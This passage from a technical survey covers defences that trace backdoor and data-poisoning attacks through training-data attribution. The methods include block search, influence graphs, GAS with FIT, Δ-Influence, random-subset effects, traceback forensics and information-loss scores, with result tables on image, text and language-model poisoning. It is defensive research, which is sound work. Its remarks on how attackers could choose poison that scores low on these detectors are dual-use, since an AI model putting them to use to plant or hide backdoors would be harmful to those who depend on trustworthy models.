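| 1 | Dirty-label, trigger A | 750 | 99.9 | 94.3 | 86.64 → 85.05 | 87.94 → 0.81 |
| 2 | Dirty-label, trigger A | 2,500 | 60.9 (99.34 after repair) | 92.25 | 86.67 → 83.39 | 96.38 → 1.44 |
| 3 | Dirty-label, trigger B | 750 | 98.0 | 74.4 | 86.39 → 84.82 | 50.49 → 1.18 |
| 4 | Dirty-label, trigger B | 2,500 | 97.7 | 80.2 | 86.23 → 84.64 | 99.21 → 2.30 |
| 5 | Clean-label, distorted | 75 | 99.9 | 93.4 | 86.89 → 83.82 | 15.66 → 0.92 |
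| 6 | Clean-label, distorted | 250 | 99.9 | 93.2 | 87.11 → 84.88 | 58.57 → 0.77 |
| 7 | Clean-label, undistorted | 250 | 97.0 | 91.1 | 87.02 → 84.19 | 26.09 → 3.56 |
| 8 | Clean-label, undistorted | 500 | 98.3 | 95.5 | 86.94 → 84.81 | 50.62 → 3.42 |

Attack success fell below 4% in every experiment. A model with no backdoor would still put about 1.7% of images from other classes into the attacker's class by mistake, if it has 85% accuracy and its errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes. Attack success ended below that level in experiments 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6, so there is no sign of a remaining backdoor in those experiments.

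The inclusion scores rank the images less well than the true poison list does. The largest drop in AUROC is in experiment 3, from 98.0% to 74.4%. At 74.4%, a poisoned image ranks below about a quarter of the clean ones on average. The attribution matrix contained enough information to separate the poisoned images almost perfectly, so the loss must come from the search or from the way the score combines its results.

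The method stopped the attack in experiment 3 without removing all the poison. The search flagged 5,000 images, and its AUROC of 74.4% means that it caught at most about 82% of the 750 poisoned ones. At least about 137 poisoned images therefore stayed in the training set, apparently too few to teach the model the trigger. The same calculation for experiment 4 leaves at least 360 of the 2,500 poisoned images. A defender who checked only the attack success rate would not know that this poison remained, and it might be enough for an attacker with a more efficient trigger.

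Accuracy fell by between 1.6 and 3.3 percentage points. The loss is hardest to justify in experiment 5, where Khaddaj and colleagues discarded 5,000 images to deal with 75 poisoned ones. Clean accuracy fell by 3.1 points, and the attack this stopped had succeeded only 16% of the time.

### When the trigger is already learned

Attribution scores can fail to reveal a very successful attack. In experiment 2, each model was trained on a random half of the data, which included about 1,250 of the 2,500 poisoned images. That was already enough for the model to learn the trigger fully, and the margin on poisoned images stayed flat as the number in the training half varied from 1,228 to 1,242.

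To fix this, Khaddaj and colleagues switched to random 30% subsets, each with about 750 poisoned images, and ran the search on the new matrix.

Experiment 4 also had 2,500 poisoned images but didn't need the repair. The two triggers seem to differ in how quickly a model learns them. With trigger A, 750 images already gave 88% attack success, and 2,500 raised this only to 96%. With trigger B, the same increase in images raised attack success from 50% to 99%. Saturation therefore depends on the trigger as well as the number of poisoned examples.

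Khaddaj and colleagues found the problem by checking the margins of images they knew to be poisoned, which a real defender can't do. The defender could instead try several subset sizes, but would have to train another large set of networks for each size and decide what to do if different sizes led to different suspects.

### How other defences compare

Khaddaj and colleagues ran four other defences on the same attacks. Activation clustering and spectral signatures look for unusual internal representations. SPECTRE refines spectral signatures by rescaling the representations to make the poison stand out more. Inverse self-paced learning, by Jin, Sun and Rinard, relies on the assumption that poisoned examples don't help the model classify clean ones.

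The table shows the attack success rate in percent after each defence. There are no SPECTRE results for experiments 2 and 4.

| Experiment | No defence | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | Spectral signatures | Inverse self-paced learning | Block search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.94 | 88.26 | 87.67 | 73.78 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 96.38 | 96.32 | – | 95.40 | 0.67 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 50.49 | 51.33 | 55.68 | 10.44 | 0.58 | 1.18 |
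| 4 | 99.21 | 99.02 | – | 95.85 | 0.75 | 2.30 |
| 5 | 15.66 | 5.35 | 7.66 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| 6 | 58.57 | 45.44 | 46.78 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| 7 | 26.09 | 23.64 | 18.48 | 9.17 | 9.90 | 3.56 |
| 8 | 50.62 | 44.82 | 44.14 | 24.72 | 26.07 | 3.42 |

Inverse self-paced learning had the lowest attack success in experiments 1 to 6. Its lead over block search was never more than 1.6 points, and most of these results are below the error rate expected from a clean model, so the differences mean little. It also lost less clean accuracy, under one point in every experiment compared with 1.6 to 3.3 points for block search. It doesn't require an attribution matrix.

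Block search did much better than inverse self-paced learning in experiments 7 and 8. In experiment 8, the attack still succeeded 26.07% of the time after inverse self-paced learning, and the model correctly classified only 71.27% of test images with the trigger. After block search, it correctly classified 84.66% of them, almost the same as without the trigger.

The likely reason is that the poisoned images in these two experiments are undistorted pictures of the target class, which probably help the model classify clean ones. Block search requires only that the trigger have a strong effect.

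These experiments favour inverse self-paced learning for a defender who expects a dirty-label attack. Block search is more attractive when the attacker may have left the labels correct, if the defender has the resources to compute the matrix. Its worst result across the eight experiments was 3.56%, compared with 26.07% for inverse self-paced learning. But all eight use the same dataset and type of network, and only two show a clear advantage.

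### An earlier search with influence functions

In *A General Framework for Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Influence Graph*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2021) used influence functions, which need only one trained model, to search for a block of training examples with high scores on one another. Khaddaj and colleagues later wrote that they knew of only one earlier proposal to use influence-based methods against backdoors, a different one that required details of the attack that a defender usually lacks.

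Sun and colleagues build an influence graph with a node for each training example. The link between two examples is weighted by the average of their influence scores on each other. They look for the group with the highest average link weight. If the group can be any size, the answer is always the two examples with the strongest link, so they assume that the defender knows how many examples are poisoned. Unlike the block objective, theirs does not correct for column totals, so it may favour examples that receive high scores from all examples.

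The local search has two versions. Greedy search starts with the strongest link and repeatedly adds the example that keeps the average weight highest. Agglomerative search starts with every example as its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose union has the highest average weight. If the final group is too large, this search removes the examples that contribute least.

On the six-example matrix with a known size of 3, greedy search starts with the near-duplicates 4 and 5 and can't drop them. Adding any third example gives an average weight of 4/3. Agglomerative search also begins by merging 4 and 5, but it can still build another group. It merges two poisoned examples and then adds the remaining one, since {1, 2, 3} has an average weight of 3.

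Sun and colleagues tested both searches on CIFAR-10 with 5% poison and on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labeled positive or negative, with 10% poison. On CIFAR-10 they removed 1.5 times as many examples as the attacker had poisoned. They retrained the model after filtering on both datasets. The table shows attack success in percent, along with the best result from the other defences they tested.

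| Data and attack | No defence | Best other defence | Greedy | Agglomerative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small pattern | 93.4 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| CIFAR-10, natural image feature | 93.4 | 82.6 | 42.5 | 41.1 |
| CIFAR-10, trigger that varies by image | 93.4 | 84.3 | 59.6 | 57.2 |
| CIFAR-10, mixture of two images | 93.4 | 75.5 | 36.2 | 34.7 |
| SST-2, inserted word | 98.6 | 7.9 | 7.7 | 4.5 |
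| SST-2, word replaced by a synonym | 98.4 | 68.1 | 17.0 | 16.7 |
| SST-2, sentence rewritten to a fixed grammatical pattern | 97.7 | 77.3 | 15.0 | 14.6 |

The searches had no advantage against the small pattern. They did much better than the other defences against subtle triggers, but attacks using those triggers on CIFAR-10 still succeeded between 35% and 57% of the time after agglomerative search. The results on text were stronger. For text, Sun and colleagues measured each training example's influence on every word of another example and used the largest value, which may help when a trigger affects only one word.

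Agglomerative search also remained effective on text when less of the data was poisoned. With 1% of SST-2 poisoned, it reduced the success rate of the rewritten-sentence attack from 57.1% to 15.5%, while the best of the four other defences tested at that poisoning rate reduced it to 37.5%.

Influence functions avoid the need to train the 100,000 networks, but Sun and colleagues' searches still require a lot of computation. The number of operations grows with *εn*³, where *ε* is the poisoned fraction and *n* is the number of examples. For 50,000 examples and 5% poison, *εn*³ is about 6 trillion. Sun and colleagues name this amount of computation as the main limitation of their method.

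### Other ways to use pairwise scores

The swap search can run on scores from any attribution method. MadryLab's *Code for "Rethinking Backdoor Attacks"* contains only the search, so the user supplies an attribution matrix and gets back one score for each example. Khaddaj and colleagues suggest in a blog post that TRAK could replace datamodels, but they give no results.

There seems to be no published test of the swap search on TRAK, TracIn or influence-function scores, and no later defence that applies it to another dataset. Testing it on these scores would be useful because the matrix takes most of the computing time. In the planted-submatrix model, a fast method can find a block of 750 examples when their average score is less than a fifth of the noise. Scores that take less computation but have larger errors might therefore be good enough for an attack of that size, although probably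 not for one with 25 examples.

Swapping has two standard alternatives, but no one seems to have published a test of either on attribution matrices that contain poison. One is a spectral search, which would give each example a fractional membership instead of counting it as in or out. The memberships that maximise *v*<sup>⊤</sup>*Wv* are then the entries of the leading eigenvector of the symmetric matrix (*W* + *W*<sup>⊤</sup>)/2. In the six-example matrix, the poisoned block has an eigenvalue of 6 and the near-duplicates have one of 4, so the leading eigenvector gives equal weight to the three poisoned examples and zero to the rest, without any guess at *k*.

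A computer can approximate this eigenvector by repeatedly multiplying the matrix by a vector. Each multiplication takes about 2.5 billion operations for 50,000 examples, so a hundred of them would take far less computation than 10,000 swap searches. But a block's eigenvalue is roughly its size times its average score, so a large natural group with weak scores can have a larger eigenvalue than a smaller poisoned one. The defender would probably have to look at several eigenvectors.

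A convex search would replace the products *v<sub>i</sub>v<sub>j</sub>* with matrix entries that can be fractional, under constraints that make every local maximum a global one. For 50,000 examples, the matrix would have about 1.25 billion distinct entries, so the defender would have to shrink the problem, perhaps by searching one class at a time.

Researchers have also used influence between training examples without searching for the densest block. *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (2021) deals with models that learn from a few labeled images and many unlabeled ones. The attacker adds a chain of unlabeled images that gradually changes from a correctly labeled image into the target. As the model learns, the label spreads along the chain to the target.

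To detect the chain, the defender records how the model's prediction for each image changes after every pass through the data. If the changes for one image tend to match those for another image one pass later, the first probably influences the second. For images *u<sub>i</sub>* and *u<sub>j</sub>*, the measure is

$$\left\| \mu_i^{(0,K-2)} - \mu_j^{(1,K-1)} \right\|^2,$$

where each *μ* lists an image's prediction changes over the passes shown, followed by its final prediction in that period. A small value suggests a strong influence. Clean images respond to many others, while the poisoned images respond mainly to one another. This difference separated the two groups perfectly in a CIFAR-10 experiment, at little extra cost, since the defender only has to save predictions during one training run. The method is designed for this particular attack, however, and an ordinary backdoor need not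 spread through the data in the same way.

*Stronger Separability, Stronger Defense* uses each example's influence on the model's parameters instead of on its outputs. The defender can apply existing outlier detectors, or even simple statistics, to these influences. They separated poisoned from clean examples better than the network's internal representations did, with a silhouette score 122% higher on average. The silhouette score measures how much closer examples are to their own group than to the other group.

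For language models, *GradSentry* (2026) gives each training example a single score instead of scoring pairs of examples. The score is the spectral entropy of the gradient that the example produces in the model's output layer, and it is high when the gradient is spread over many directions. Clean examples mostly reinforce directions that the model already uses, while poisoned examples also train the model to respond to the trigger, which spreads their gradients more widely. Doubling the dataset doubles the number of scores, whereas it quadruples the size of a pairwise attribution matrix.

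## Scoring training examples from a known bad output

A defender who has seen the model produce a bad output needs only one column of the attribution matrix. The defender uses that output as the query and ranks the training examples by their scores in its column. If the query is a new input rather than a training example, the defender adds a column for it to the matrix.

In the six-example matrix, a new input with the trigger might get a score of 3 from each of the three poisoned examples and zero from the rest. Sorting the examples by these scores puts the poisoned ones at the top. The near-duplicates, whose scores of 4 could mislead the block search, don't affect this output.

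A single column takes far less computation than the full matrix, and the defender can rank its scores without guessing how many examples are poisoned. Using one column also suits triggerless attacks, where the poisoned examples all push one target towards the wrong class but may have little influence on one another.

The defender needs the exact input, the wrong output, and a reason to suspect poison rather than an ordinary mistake, because a classifier with 85% accuracy gets 1,500 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images wrong even without an attack. For a language model, the query must also pair the trigger with the harmful answer, because *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) found that only this combination matches the backdoor's behaviour.

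### Why well-learned poison gets low scores

Each gradient dot product in TracIn equals the product of the two gradients' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine shows whether the two examples push the model's parameters in the same direction, but the length of the training example's gradient mostly reflects how badly the model fits that example.

Suppose the query's gradient has length 1. A poisoned example that the model fits almost perfectly has a gradient of length 0.001 and a cosine of 0.9 with the query, so its score is 0.0009. A clean example that the model fits poorly has a gradient of length 0.5 and a cosine of 0.05, so its score is 0.025. The clean example ranks higher, with about 28 times the score, although it has little to do with the query.

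Hammoudeh and Lowd call this the low-loss penalty and demonstrate it with a deliberately easy problem. They trained networks to tell frogs from airplanes using 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and added 150 handwritten zeros from the MNIST digit collection, labeled "airplane". Networks trained on the photographs alone misclassified zeros 47.5% of the time, so the photographs had little overall effect on how the networks classified zeros. With the zeros added to the training data, the networks always classified new zeros as airplanes.

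The 150 zeros were clearly responsible, but none of the four standard methods reliably ranked them among the top five training examples for a new zero. Influence functions gave the highest scores to images of frogs. The networks had learned the zeros so well that the loss on them was generally several orders of magnitude lower than the loss on the photographs.

### GAS

Dividing each gradient in TracIn by its length gives gradient aggregated similarity, or GAS. Apart from a constant factor, the score is

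$$\text{GAS}(z_i, z_j) = \sum_t \eta_t \, \frac{\nabla L(z_i, \theta_t)^\top \nabla L(z_j, \theta_t)}{\|\nabla L(z_i, \theta_t)\| \; \|\nabla L(z_j, \theta_t)\|} ,$$

where *z<sub>j</sub>* is the query, labeled with the model's own prediction. The fraction is the cosine between the two gradients at checkpoint *t*. In the invented example, the poisoned example now scores 0.9 and the clean one 0.05.

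Dividing by the length of the query's gradient also matters, because this length varies between checkpoints. Without the division, the sum could depend mostly on a few early checkpoints where the model's answer was still changing.

With this change, the top five examples in the frog and airplane experiment were consistently zeros. AUPRC rose by a factor of up to 25, and GAS had the highest AUPRC.

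A few layers can still dominate the cosine similarity. In a network with a planted backdoor, the first and last layers held 0.04% of the parameters but accounted for more than half of the length of the target's gradient. A variant called GAS-L therefore normalises each layer's gradient separately.

Normalising also discards some useful information. A training example with a large gradient moves the model further, but GAS treats a tiny gradient and a large one as equally important if they point the same way.

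### Finding the attacked input

Hammoudeh and Lowd use GAS in a procedure called FIT (framework for identifying targets) to find the attacked output in a list. FIT searches for outputs with an unusual number of highly influential training examples.

For each output on the list, FIT computes the GAS score *v<sub>i</sub>* of every training example and converts it to

$$a_i = \frac{v_i - \text{median}(v)}{Q(v)} .$$

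*Q* measures the spread of the scores. It is about 2.22 times the 25th percentile of the absolute differences between pairs of scores, so a minority of extreme scores barely changes it. A standard deviation would be a poor choice because the poisoned examples' scores would inflate it.

FIT then ranks the outputs by their *κ*-th largest *a<sub>i</sub>*, usually with *κ* = 10. If 10,000 scores follow a bell curve, the tenth largest is about 3.1. If 150 poisoned examples all score above 6, the tenth largest is also above 6, and the output stands out. One natural near-duplicate with a score of 12 would not make the output stand out.

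To remove the poison, the defender deletes the examples that score above a high cut-off, retrains the model and checks the suspect output again. If the output is still wrong, the defender recomputes the scores and repeats the process, lowering the cut-off as needed. The defender therefore doesn't need to know in advance how many examples to remove.

Hammoudeh and Lowd tested this on four attacks. In the speech attack, a burst of white noise made a network misclassify a spoken digit. The image backdoors used one or four altered pixels or a faint noise pattern. The other two attacks were triggerless, one targeting a single film review and the other a single photograph. Each pair of figures below gives the GAS result first, then the GAS-L result.

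| Attack | Clean examples | Poisoned examples | Poison removed (%) | Clean data removed (%) | Change in clean accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech backdoor | 3,000 | 21–28 | 98.4 / 98.1 | 0.07 / 0.17 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Image backdoor | 9,850 | 150 | 87.6 / 92.3 | 0.50 / 0.73 | −0.1 / −0.1 |
| Triggerless, text | 67,349 | 50 | 99.6 / 99.9 | 0.02 / 0.03 | +0.2 / +0.1 |
| Triggerless, image | 24,950 | 50 | 65.1 / 58.6 | 0.02 / 0.03 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

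The procedure continues until the attack on the chosen target fails, so a better test is whether the backdoor still works on other inputs with the trigger. For speech, the backdoor's success rate on those inputs fell from 100% to 4.7% with GAS. For images, it fell from 90.5% to 11.9% with GAS and to 6.7% with GAS-L.

On the image backdoor, GAS removed about 49 clean images along with 131 poisoned ones, while the block search discarded thousands of clean images in every experiment. The datasets and attacks differ, but the gap shows how much a known target can help in deciding when to stop removing examples.

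FIT also found the targets with a nearly perfect ranking for both backdoors and for the film reviews. In the triggerless image attack, it usually ranked the target first among 451 candidates.

The search takes a lot of computation when the list is long, because it compares every output on the list with every training example at every checkpoint. For the film reviews, Hammoudeh and Lowd first ranked the candidates using only a few checkpoints, then computed the full scores for the most suspicious ones.

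FIT can miss an attack with fewer than *κ* poisoned examples. It can also fail if the attacker poisons 10% or more of the data, since the poisoned examples are then too common to be outliers. An attacker who knows about GAS might choose examples that score low on it.

### Changing the query and scoring again

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Δ-Influence*, start from one known bad output and look at how the influence scores change when they alter it. They give the input a random different label and transform the image, for example by rotating it, blurring it or changing its colours. They then recompute the influence of every training example, using EK-FAC:

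$$\Delta_{ij} = \text{influence of } i \text{ on altered query } j \;-\; \text{influence of } i \text{ on the original query} .$$

A poisoned example supports the attacker's label, so its influence should fall sharply when the query has a different one. (This uses the convention that positive influence means support. The formula printed in the paper has the opposite sign.)

An example with three classes shows why relabeling has such a large effect. Suppose the model gives the attacker's class, A, a probability of 0.98 and the other two classes 0.01 each. The gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is the list of probabilities with 1 subtracted from the labeled class's entry, so for label A it is (−0.02, 0.01, 0.01). A poisoned example that the model fits equally well has the same gradient. The dot product of the two gradients, ignoring the Hessian and the rest of the network, is 0.0006.

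If the defender relabels the query as B, its list becomes (0.98, −0.99, 0.01) and the product drops to −0.0294, a change 50 times the size of the original score. The model assigns such a high probability to the attacker's label that the query has almost no gradient until the defender relabels it.

The influence of clean class A examples can also fall if they share features with the query. The image transformations change which clean examples resemble the query, so a clean example's influence is less likely to fall under every transformation. Li and colleagues flag an example if its influence falls past a threshold under all but a few of the transformations, usually all but one.

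Suppose there are eight transformations, and a clean example crosses the threshold half the time while a poisoned one does 95% of the time. If the results are independent, about 94% of poisoned examples cross it at least seven times out of eight, but only 3.5% of clean examples do. In a set with 49,500 clean examples, that is still about 1,740 false alarms.

Li and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. They poisoned 500 images in CIFAR-10 and 125 in CIFAR-100, except for the patch attack on CIFAR-100, which needed 350. The frequency trigger is a faint pattern that covers the whole image. Each table cell gives precision, recall and AUROC, in percent.

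| Data and attack | Δ-Influence | EK-FAC | TRAK | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, patch | 17.6 / 99.1 / 95 | 2.8 / 67.1 / 87 | 1.9 / 93.6 / 60 | 2.2 / 94.9 / 79 | 3.6 / 88.3 / 82 |
| CIFAR-10, frequency trigger | 13.3 / 100 / 96 | 2.9 / 100 / 89 | 1.4 / 70.6 / 73 | 2.2 / 99.1 / 77 | 1.3 / 88.3 / 53 |
| CIFAR-10, Witches' Brew | 3.3 / 19.4 / 38 | 0.8 / 17.4 / 57 | 1.0 / 49.8 / 50 | 2.1 / 93.4 / 75 | 1.4 / 96.8 / 88 |
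| CIFAR-100, patch | 37.3 / 96.9 / 82 | 3.2 / 70.0 / 71 | 1.4 / 100 / 58 | 1.6 / 96.3 / 78 | 1.3 / 82.6 / 76 |
| CIFAR-100, frequency trigger | 2.9 / 100 / 96 | 0.9 / 96.8 / 94 | 0.5 / 96.8 / 79 | 0.6 / 100 / 79 | 0.5 / 78.4 / 72 |
| CIFAR-100, Witches' Brew | 2.1 / 62.4 / 75 | 0.4 / 47.2 / 68 | 0.2 / 48.0 / 49 | 0.3 / 55.2 / 53 | 0.3 / 35.2 / 58 |

After Li and colleagues removed the images flagged by Δ-Influence and retrained, attack success was below 5% in all six cases. With EK-FAC and activation clustering, it was below 5% in three cases each.

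Δ-Influence had the highest precision of these five methods in every row, but it flagged many clean images. For the frequency trigger on CIFAR-10, it flagged about 3,760 images to catch 500 poisoned ones. EK-FAC flagged about 17,200, more than a third of the dataset.

Against the Witches' Brew attack on CIFAR-10, the method had an AUROC of 38%, which is worse than random, and found only about 97 of the 500 poisoned images. Removing the images it flagged still stopped the attack. When Li and colleagues instead removed the other 403 or so poisoned images, the attack succeeded every time. They conclude that only a few of the poisoned images make this attack succeed.

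However, the first removal, at 3.3% precision, also took out about 2,840 clean images, some of which may have supported the wrong answer too, while the second removed only poison. Removing just the 97 poisoned images would have been a cleaner test. A sixth method, which looks for unusual frequencies in the images and needs no bad output, was much better at finding the poison in this case, with 10.2% precision and 93.6% recall.

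The label change is mainly responsible for finding the poison, while the image changes mainly keep clean examples from being flagged. With the patch trigger on CIFAR-10, changing only the label gave 97.5% recall but 4.0% precision. Changing only the image gave 68.9% recall and 14.4% precision. On the frequency trigger, image changes alone found 26.4% of the poison.

### More than one bad output

A backdoor can produce many bad outputs, and each one gives the defender more evidence. Li and colleagues tested this on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They looked for training examples that were flagged for most of the known bad outputs, and compared Δ-Influence with EK-FAC scores combined in the same way. The table gives precision in percent. Recall was above 97% throughout.

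| Known bad outputs | Patch, Δ-Influence | Patch, EK-FAC | Frequency trigger, Δ-Influence | Frequency trigger, EK-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.0 | 22.1 | 25.8 | 10.5 |
| 5 | 66.7 | 34.2 | 27.5 | 21.8 |
| 10 | 67.2 | 48.9 | 28.7 | 24.2 |

One bad output with transformations was about as useful as ten without them. For Δ-Influence, most of the benefit came from the first five transformations, and the benefit was small for the frequency trigger.

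In the Witches' Brew experiment, finding the poisoned examples in Imagenette took about half an hour on one A100 GPU. Choosing the thresholds is difficult in practice. Li and colleagues tuned them by measuring detection performance on a small validation set, which requires some examples already known to be poisoned, and a defender with a single bad output may not have any.

*Unlearning-Enhanced Website Fingerprinting Attack* (2025) applies the same idea to network traffic instead of images, on a model that guesses which websites people are visiting. It also transforms the abnormal test inputs and compares influence scores before and after the transformation.

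### Training on random subsets

Saturation remains a problem for any score that measures effects near the full training set. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports a backdoor experiment on CIFAR-10 in which removing a random half of the data had no visible effect on the bad output. The output changed only when between 10% and 50% of the data remained.

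Lin and colleagues avoid having to pick one subset size by averaging over many. They choose an inclusion probability *p* at random from a fixed list, include each training example with that probability, and train a model on the result. Let *U(S)* be the score that a model trained on subset *S* gives to the wrong label for the query. The average marginal effect of example *i* is

$$\text{AME}_i = \mathbb{E}_{p}\, \mathbb{E}_{S} \big[ U(S \cup \{i\}) - U(S) \big] ,$$

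where *S* does not contain *i*.

They estimate all the effects together with a penalised regression like the one for datamodels. Instead of coding an included example as 1 and an omitted one as 0, the regression uses 1/*p* and −1/(1 − *p*), both multiplied by the same constant. These values average to zero for every *p*, which keeps the choice of subset size from distorting the estimates.

To set a cut-off, Lin and colleagues also add an imaginary example, called a knockoff, to the regression for each training example. The knockoff is randomly assigned to subsets in the same way as the real example but is never used in training, so any weight it receives must be noise. They then subtract each knockoff's weight from the real example's weight, counting negative weights as zero.

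If 40 differences are above a cut-off and two are below minus that cut-off, about two of the 40 (5%) are probably false alarms. The defender can use the lowest cut-off that keeps this estimated percentage below a chosen limit.

Their experiments use *c k* log<sub>2</sub> *N* models, where *k* is the number of poisoned sources, *N* is the total number of sources, and *c* is a constant between 8 and 48. A source can be one training example or a group of examples, such as everything from one user or web address. The model counts below follow from this formula.

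| Data | Sources | Poisoned sources | Models, approx. | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, triggerless | 4,960 images | 10 | 980 | 96.1 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10, backdoor | 50,000 images | 50 | 12,500 | 96.9 | 54.4 |
| CIFAR-10, backdoor, fine-tuned models | 50,000 images | 50 | 18,700 | 97.5 | 87.1 |
| ImageNet, backdoor, fine-tuned models | 5,025 web addresses | 5 | 740 | 100 | 78.0 |
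| Amazon reviews, backdoor, fine-tuned models | 1,000 users | 11 | 2,600 | 99.0 | 97.3 |

To save time, Lin and colleagues made some of these models by fine-tuning the original model on each subset instead of training from scratch. The defender can also reuse the same models for other bad outputs. In one test with three backdoors of 20 images each, the method traced each bad output to the right backdoor, with about 96% to 97% precision.

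Precision is much higher than for Δ-Influence, but the number of models to train grows with the number of poisoned sources. With *c* = 16, tracing 750 poisoned images among 50,000 would take about 187,000 models, more than Khaddaj and colleagues trained for a full attribution matrix. Lin and colleagues also knew *k* when they chose how many models to train. The method is best suited to small attacks or to data from few sources.

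### Ruling out innocent groups

Another way around saturation is to test whole groups of examples instead of scoring each one, as Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues did in *Traceback of Data Poisoning Attacks in Neural Networks* (2021). They call this kind of investigation forensics, and it works in rounds:

1. For each remaining training example, estimate how the parameters of the model's last layer would change if the model had not learned it.
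2. Use these estimates to split the examples into two clusters.
3. Fine-tune the original model to forget one cluster while remembering the rest of the training data. To forget an example here means giving every class the same probability.
4. If the loss on the bad output doesn't rise, treat the cluster as innocent and set it aside.
5. Repeat with the examples that remain until no further cluster can be ruled out.

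The last test gives a clear result when the clusters separate well. In a backdoor attack on CIFAR-10, the original model had a loss of 0.09 on the bad output. The loss fell to 0.02 when the model unlearned an innocent cluster and rose to 6.91 when it unlearned a poisoned one.

Across nine combinations of attack and dataset, including Witches' Brew on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, precision was at least 98.4% and recall at least 96.8%. On one GPU, the search took about 11 minutes for the CIFAR-10 backdoor and 2.4 hours for ImageNet. Shan and colleagues also tried influence functions, which had under 69% precision and recall on CIFAR-10 and had not finished on ImageNet after 15 days on four GPUs.

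The dirty-label experiments poisoned 10% of the data by default, but precision stayed above 98.1% and recall above 96.9% when the rate varied from 0.1% to 50%. The clustering is probably the weak point. If it split a large set of poisoned examples evenly, the model could forget either half and still produce the bad output because of the other. The test might then label both halves as clean.

Later forensic work often relies on records that the system keeps. According to *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026), when many participants train a model jointly, investigators usually assume that someone stored the gradients each participant sent. When a language model looks up documents before it answers, investigators can trace a bad answer to those documents. Code-completion models typically have neither kind of record.

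### Measuring lost information

*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* asks how much less certain the model would be about the query without a particular set of training examples. Its score for a set *S* is

$$H[f_* \mid D \setminus S] - H[f_* \mid D] ,$$

where *D* is the training data, *f<sub>\*</sub>* is the output on the query, and *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A trained network gives only a single output, so the method replaces it with a simpler statistical model, built from the network's gradients, that also has a variance. The score is then half the logarithm of the ratio between the variances without and with *S*. If removing a set doubles the variance, its score is about 0.35.

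Scoring every possible set would take too long, so the method builds the set one example at a time. It takes the earlier choices into account, unlike a ranking that scores each example on its own.

The backdoor test used CIFAR-10 with a different 3×3 pattern for each class and 50 poisoned images per pattern. For each of 100 triggered queries, the methods returned 50 training images. The table shows what share of the 50 relevant poisoned images they found.

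| Method | Poison found in the top 50 (%) |
|---|---|
| Information loss | 100 |
| Similarity of internal representations | 98.5 |
| Influence functions (EK-FAC) | 5.8 |
| Random choice | 1.1 |
| Gradient product, final model only | 1.0 |
| TRAK | 0.9 |

The low-loss penalty may explain the poor results for EK-FAC, the gradient product and TRAK. All three give less weight to examples that the model fits well, and they used only the final model, not early checkpoints. Information loss does not use the training labels. It uses the gradient of a raw output, and this gradient does not shrink as the model becomes more confident.

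But comparing internal representations worked almost as well and needs no gradients. The patterns in this test were probably easy to recognise, so the result may not hold for triggers that leave the representations almost unchanged. Judging by the random result, the pool probably held about 5,000 candidates, since random choice among all 50,000 images would find only 0.1%. The comparison did not include GAS, which removes the low-loss penalty in a different way.

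All scores from a single trained model have another source of error, because a second training run could rank the examples differently. *f-INE* (2025) accounts for this randomness in its score. In one test, an attacker had biased some of a language model's training instructions against Joe Biden. The top 20% of *f-INE*'s ranking contained more than 60% of the poisoned instructions, compared with 44% for LESS, an existing gradient method.

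### Comparing the methods

The best results below can't be used to rank the five methods, because they come from different datasets, attacks and poison rates, and the main experiments don't compare any two of the methods directly. It is more practical to compare the methods by what they require. GAS needs checkpoints saved during training, while Δ-Influence and information loss can work from the finished model and its training data. Training on random subsets and ruling out groups both require training or fine-tuning more models.

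| Method | Input needed besides the training data | Rule | Main cost | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAS with FIT | Checkpoints and a list of outputs to check | Flag examples whose gradients point unusually close to the query's | Gradients for every training example at every checkpoint | Removed 99.6% of 50 poisoned texts and 0.02% of 67,349 clean ones |
| Δ-Influence | Finished model, one bad output and tuned thresholds | Flag examples whose influence falls under nearly all changes to the query | Influence scores for the query and each altered copy | Attack success below 5% in all six CIFAR experiments |
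| Random subsets | One bad output and the training procedure | Flag examples with a larger average effect than their knockoffs suggest is noise | Hundreds to thousands of models, reusable for other queries | 97.5% precision and 87.1% recall with 50 poisoned images in 50,000 |
| Ruling out groups | Finished model, one bad output and the training procedure | Keep the examples left after setting aside every innocent cluster | A few rounds of clustering and fine-tuning | At least 98.4% precision and 96.8% recall in nine experiments |
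| Information loss | Finished model and one bad output | Choose the examples whose removal most increases uncertainty about the query | One pass over the training data, then a search for each query | Found all 50 relevant poisoned images in the top 50 |

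## Tracing poison in language-model training data

Most queries in the previous section were images, each with one predicted class. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. A defender who wants to trace a bad answer must first choose which number to attribute to the training examples.

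### Choosing what to attribute

The usual choice is the response loss, which is the average of −log *p* over the tokens in the response, where *p* is the probability the model gives to each token. It works poorly when only a small part of the response is wrong.

Suppose a response has 49 tokens of explanation followed by a one-letter answer, and a backdoor changes only the letter. A poisoned training example might lower the loss on the letter by 4 without affecting the other tokens, which lowers the response's average loss by 4/50, or 0.08. A clean example on the same topic might lower the loss on each explanation token by 0.1, which lowers the average by 0.098. The clean example then ranks higher, although it didn't help cause the wrong letter.

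The defender can avoid this by attributing only the logit of the chosen letter (the answer logit) or its margin over the next-best letter (the answer margin).

*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* separates a gradient-based score into three parts:

$$\text{score}(q, z) = -\eta \; s_B(q)^\top \, K(q, z) \; s_\ell(z) .$$

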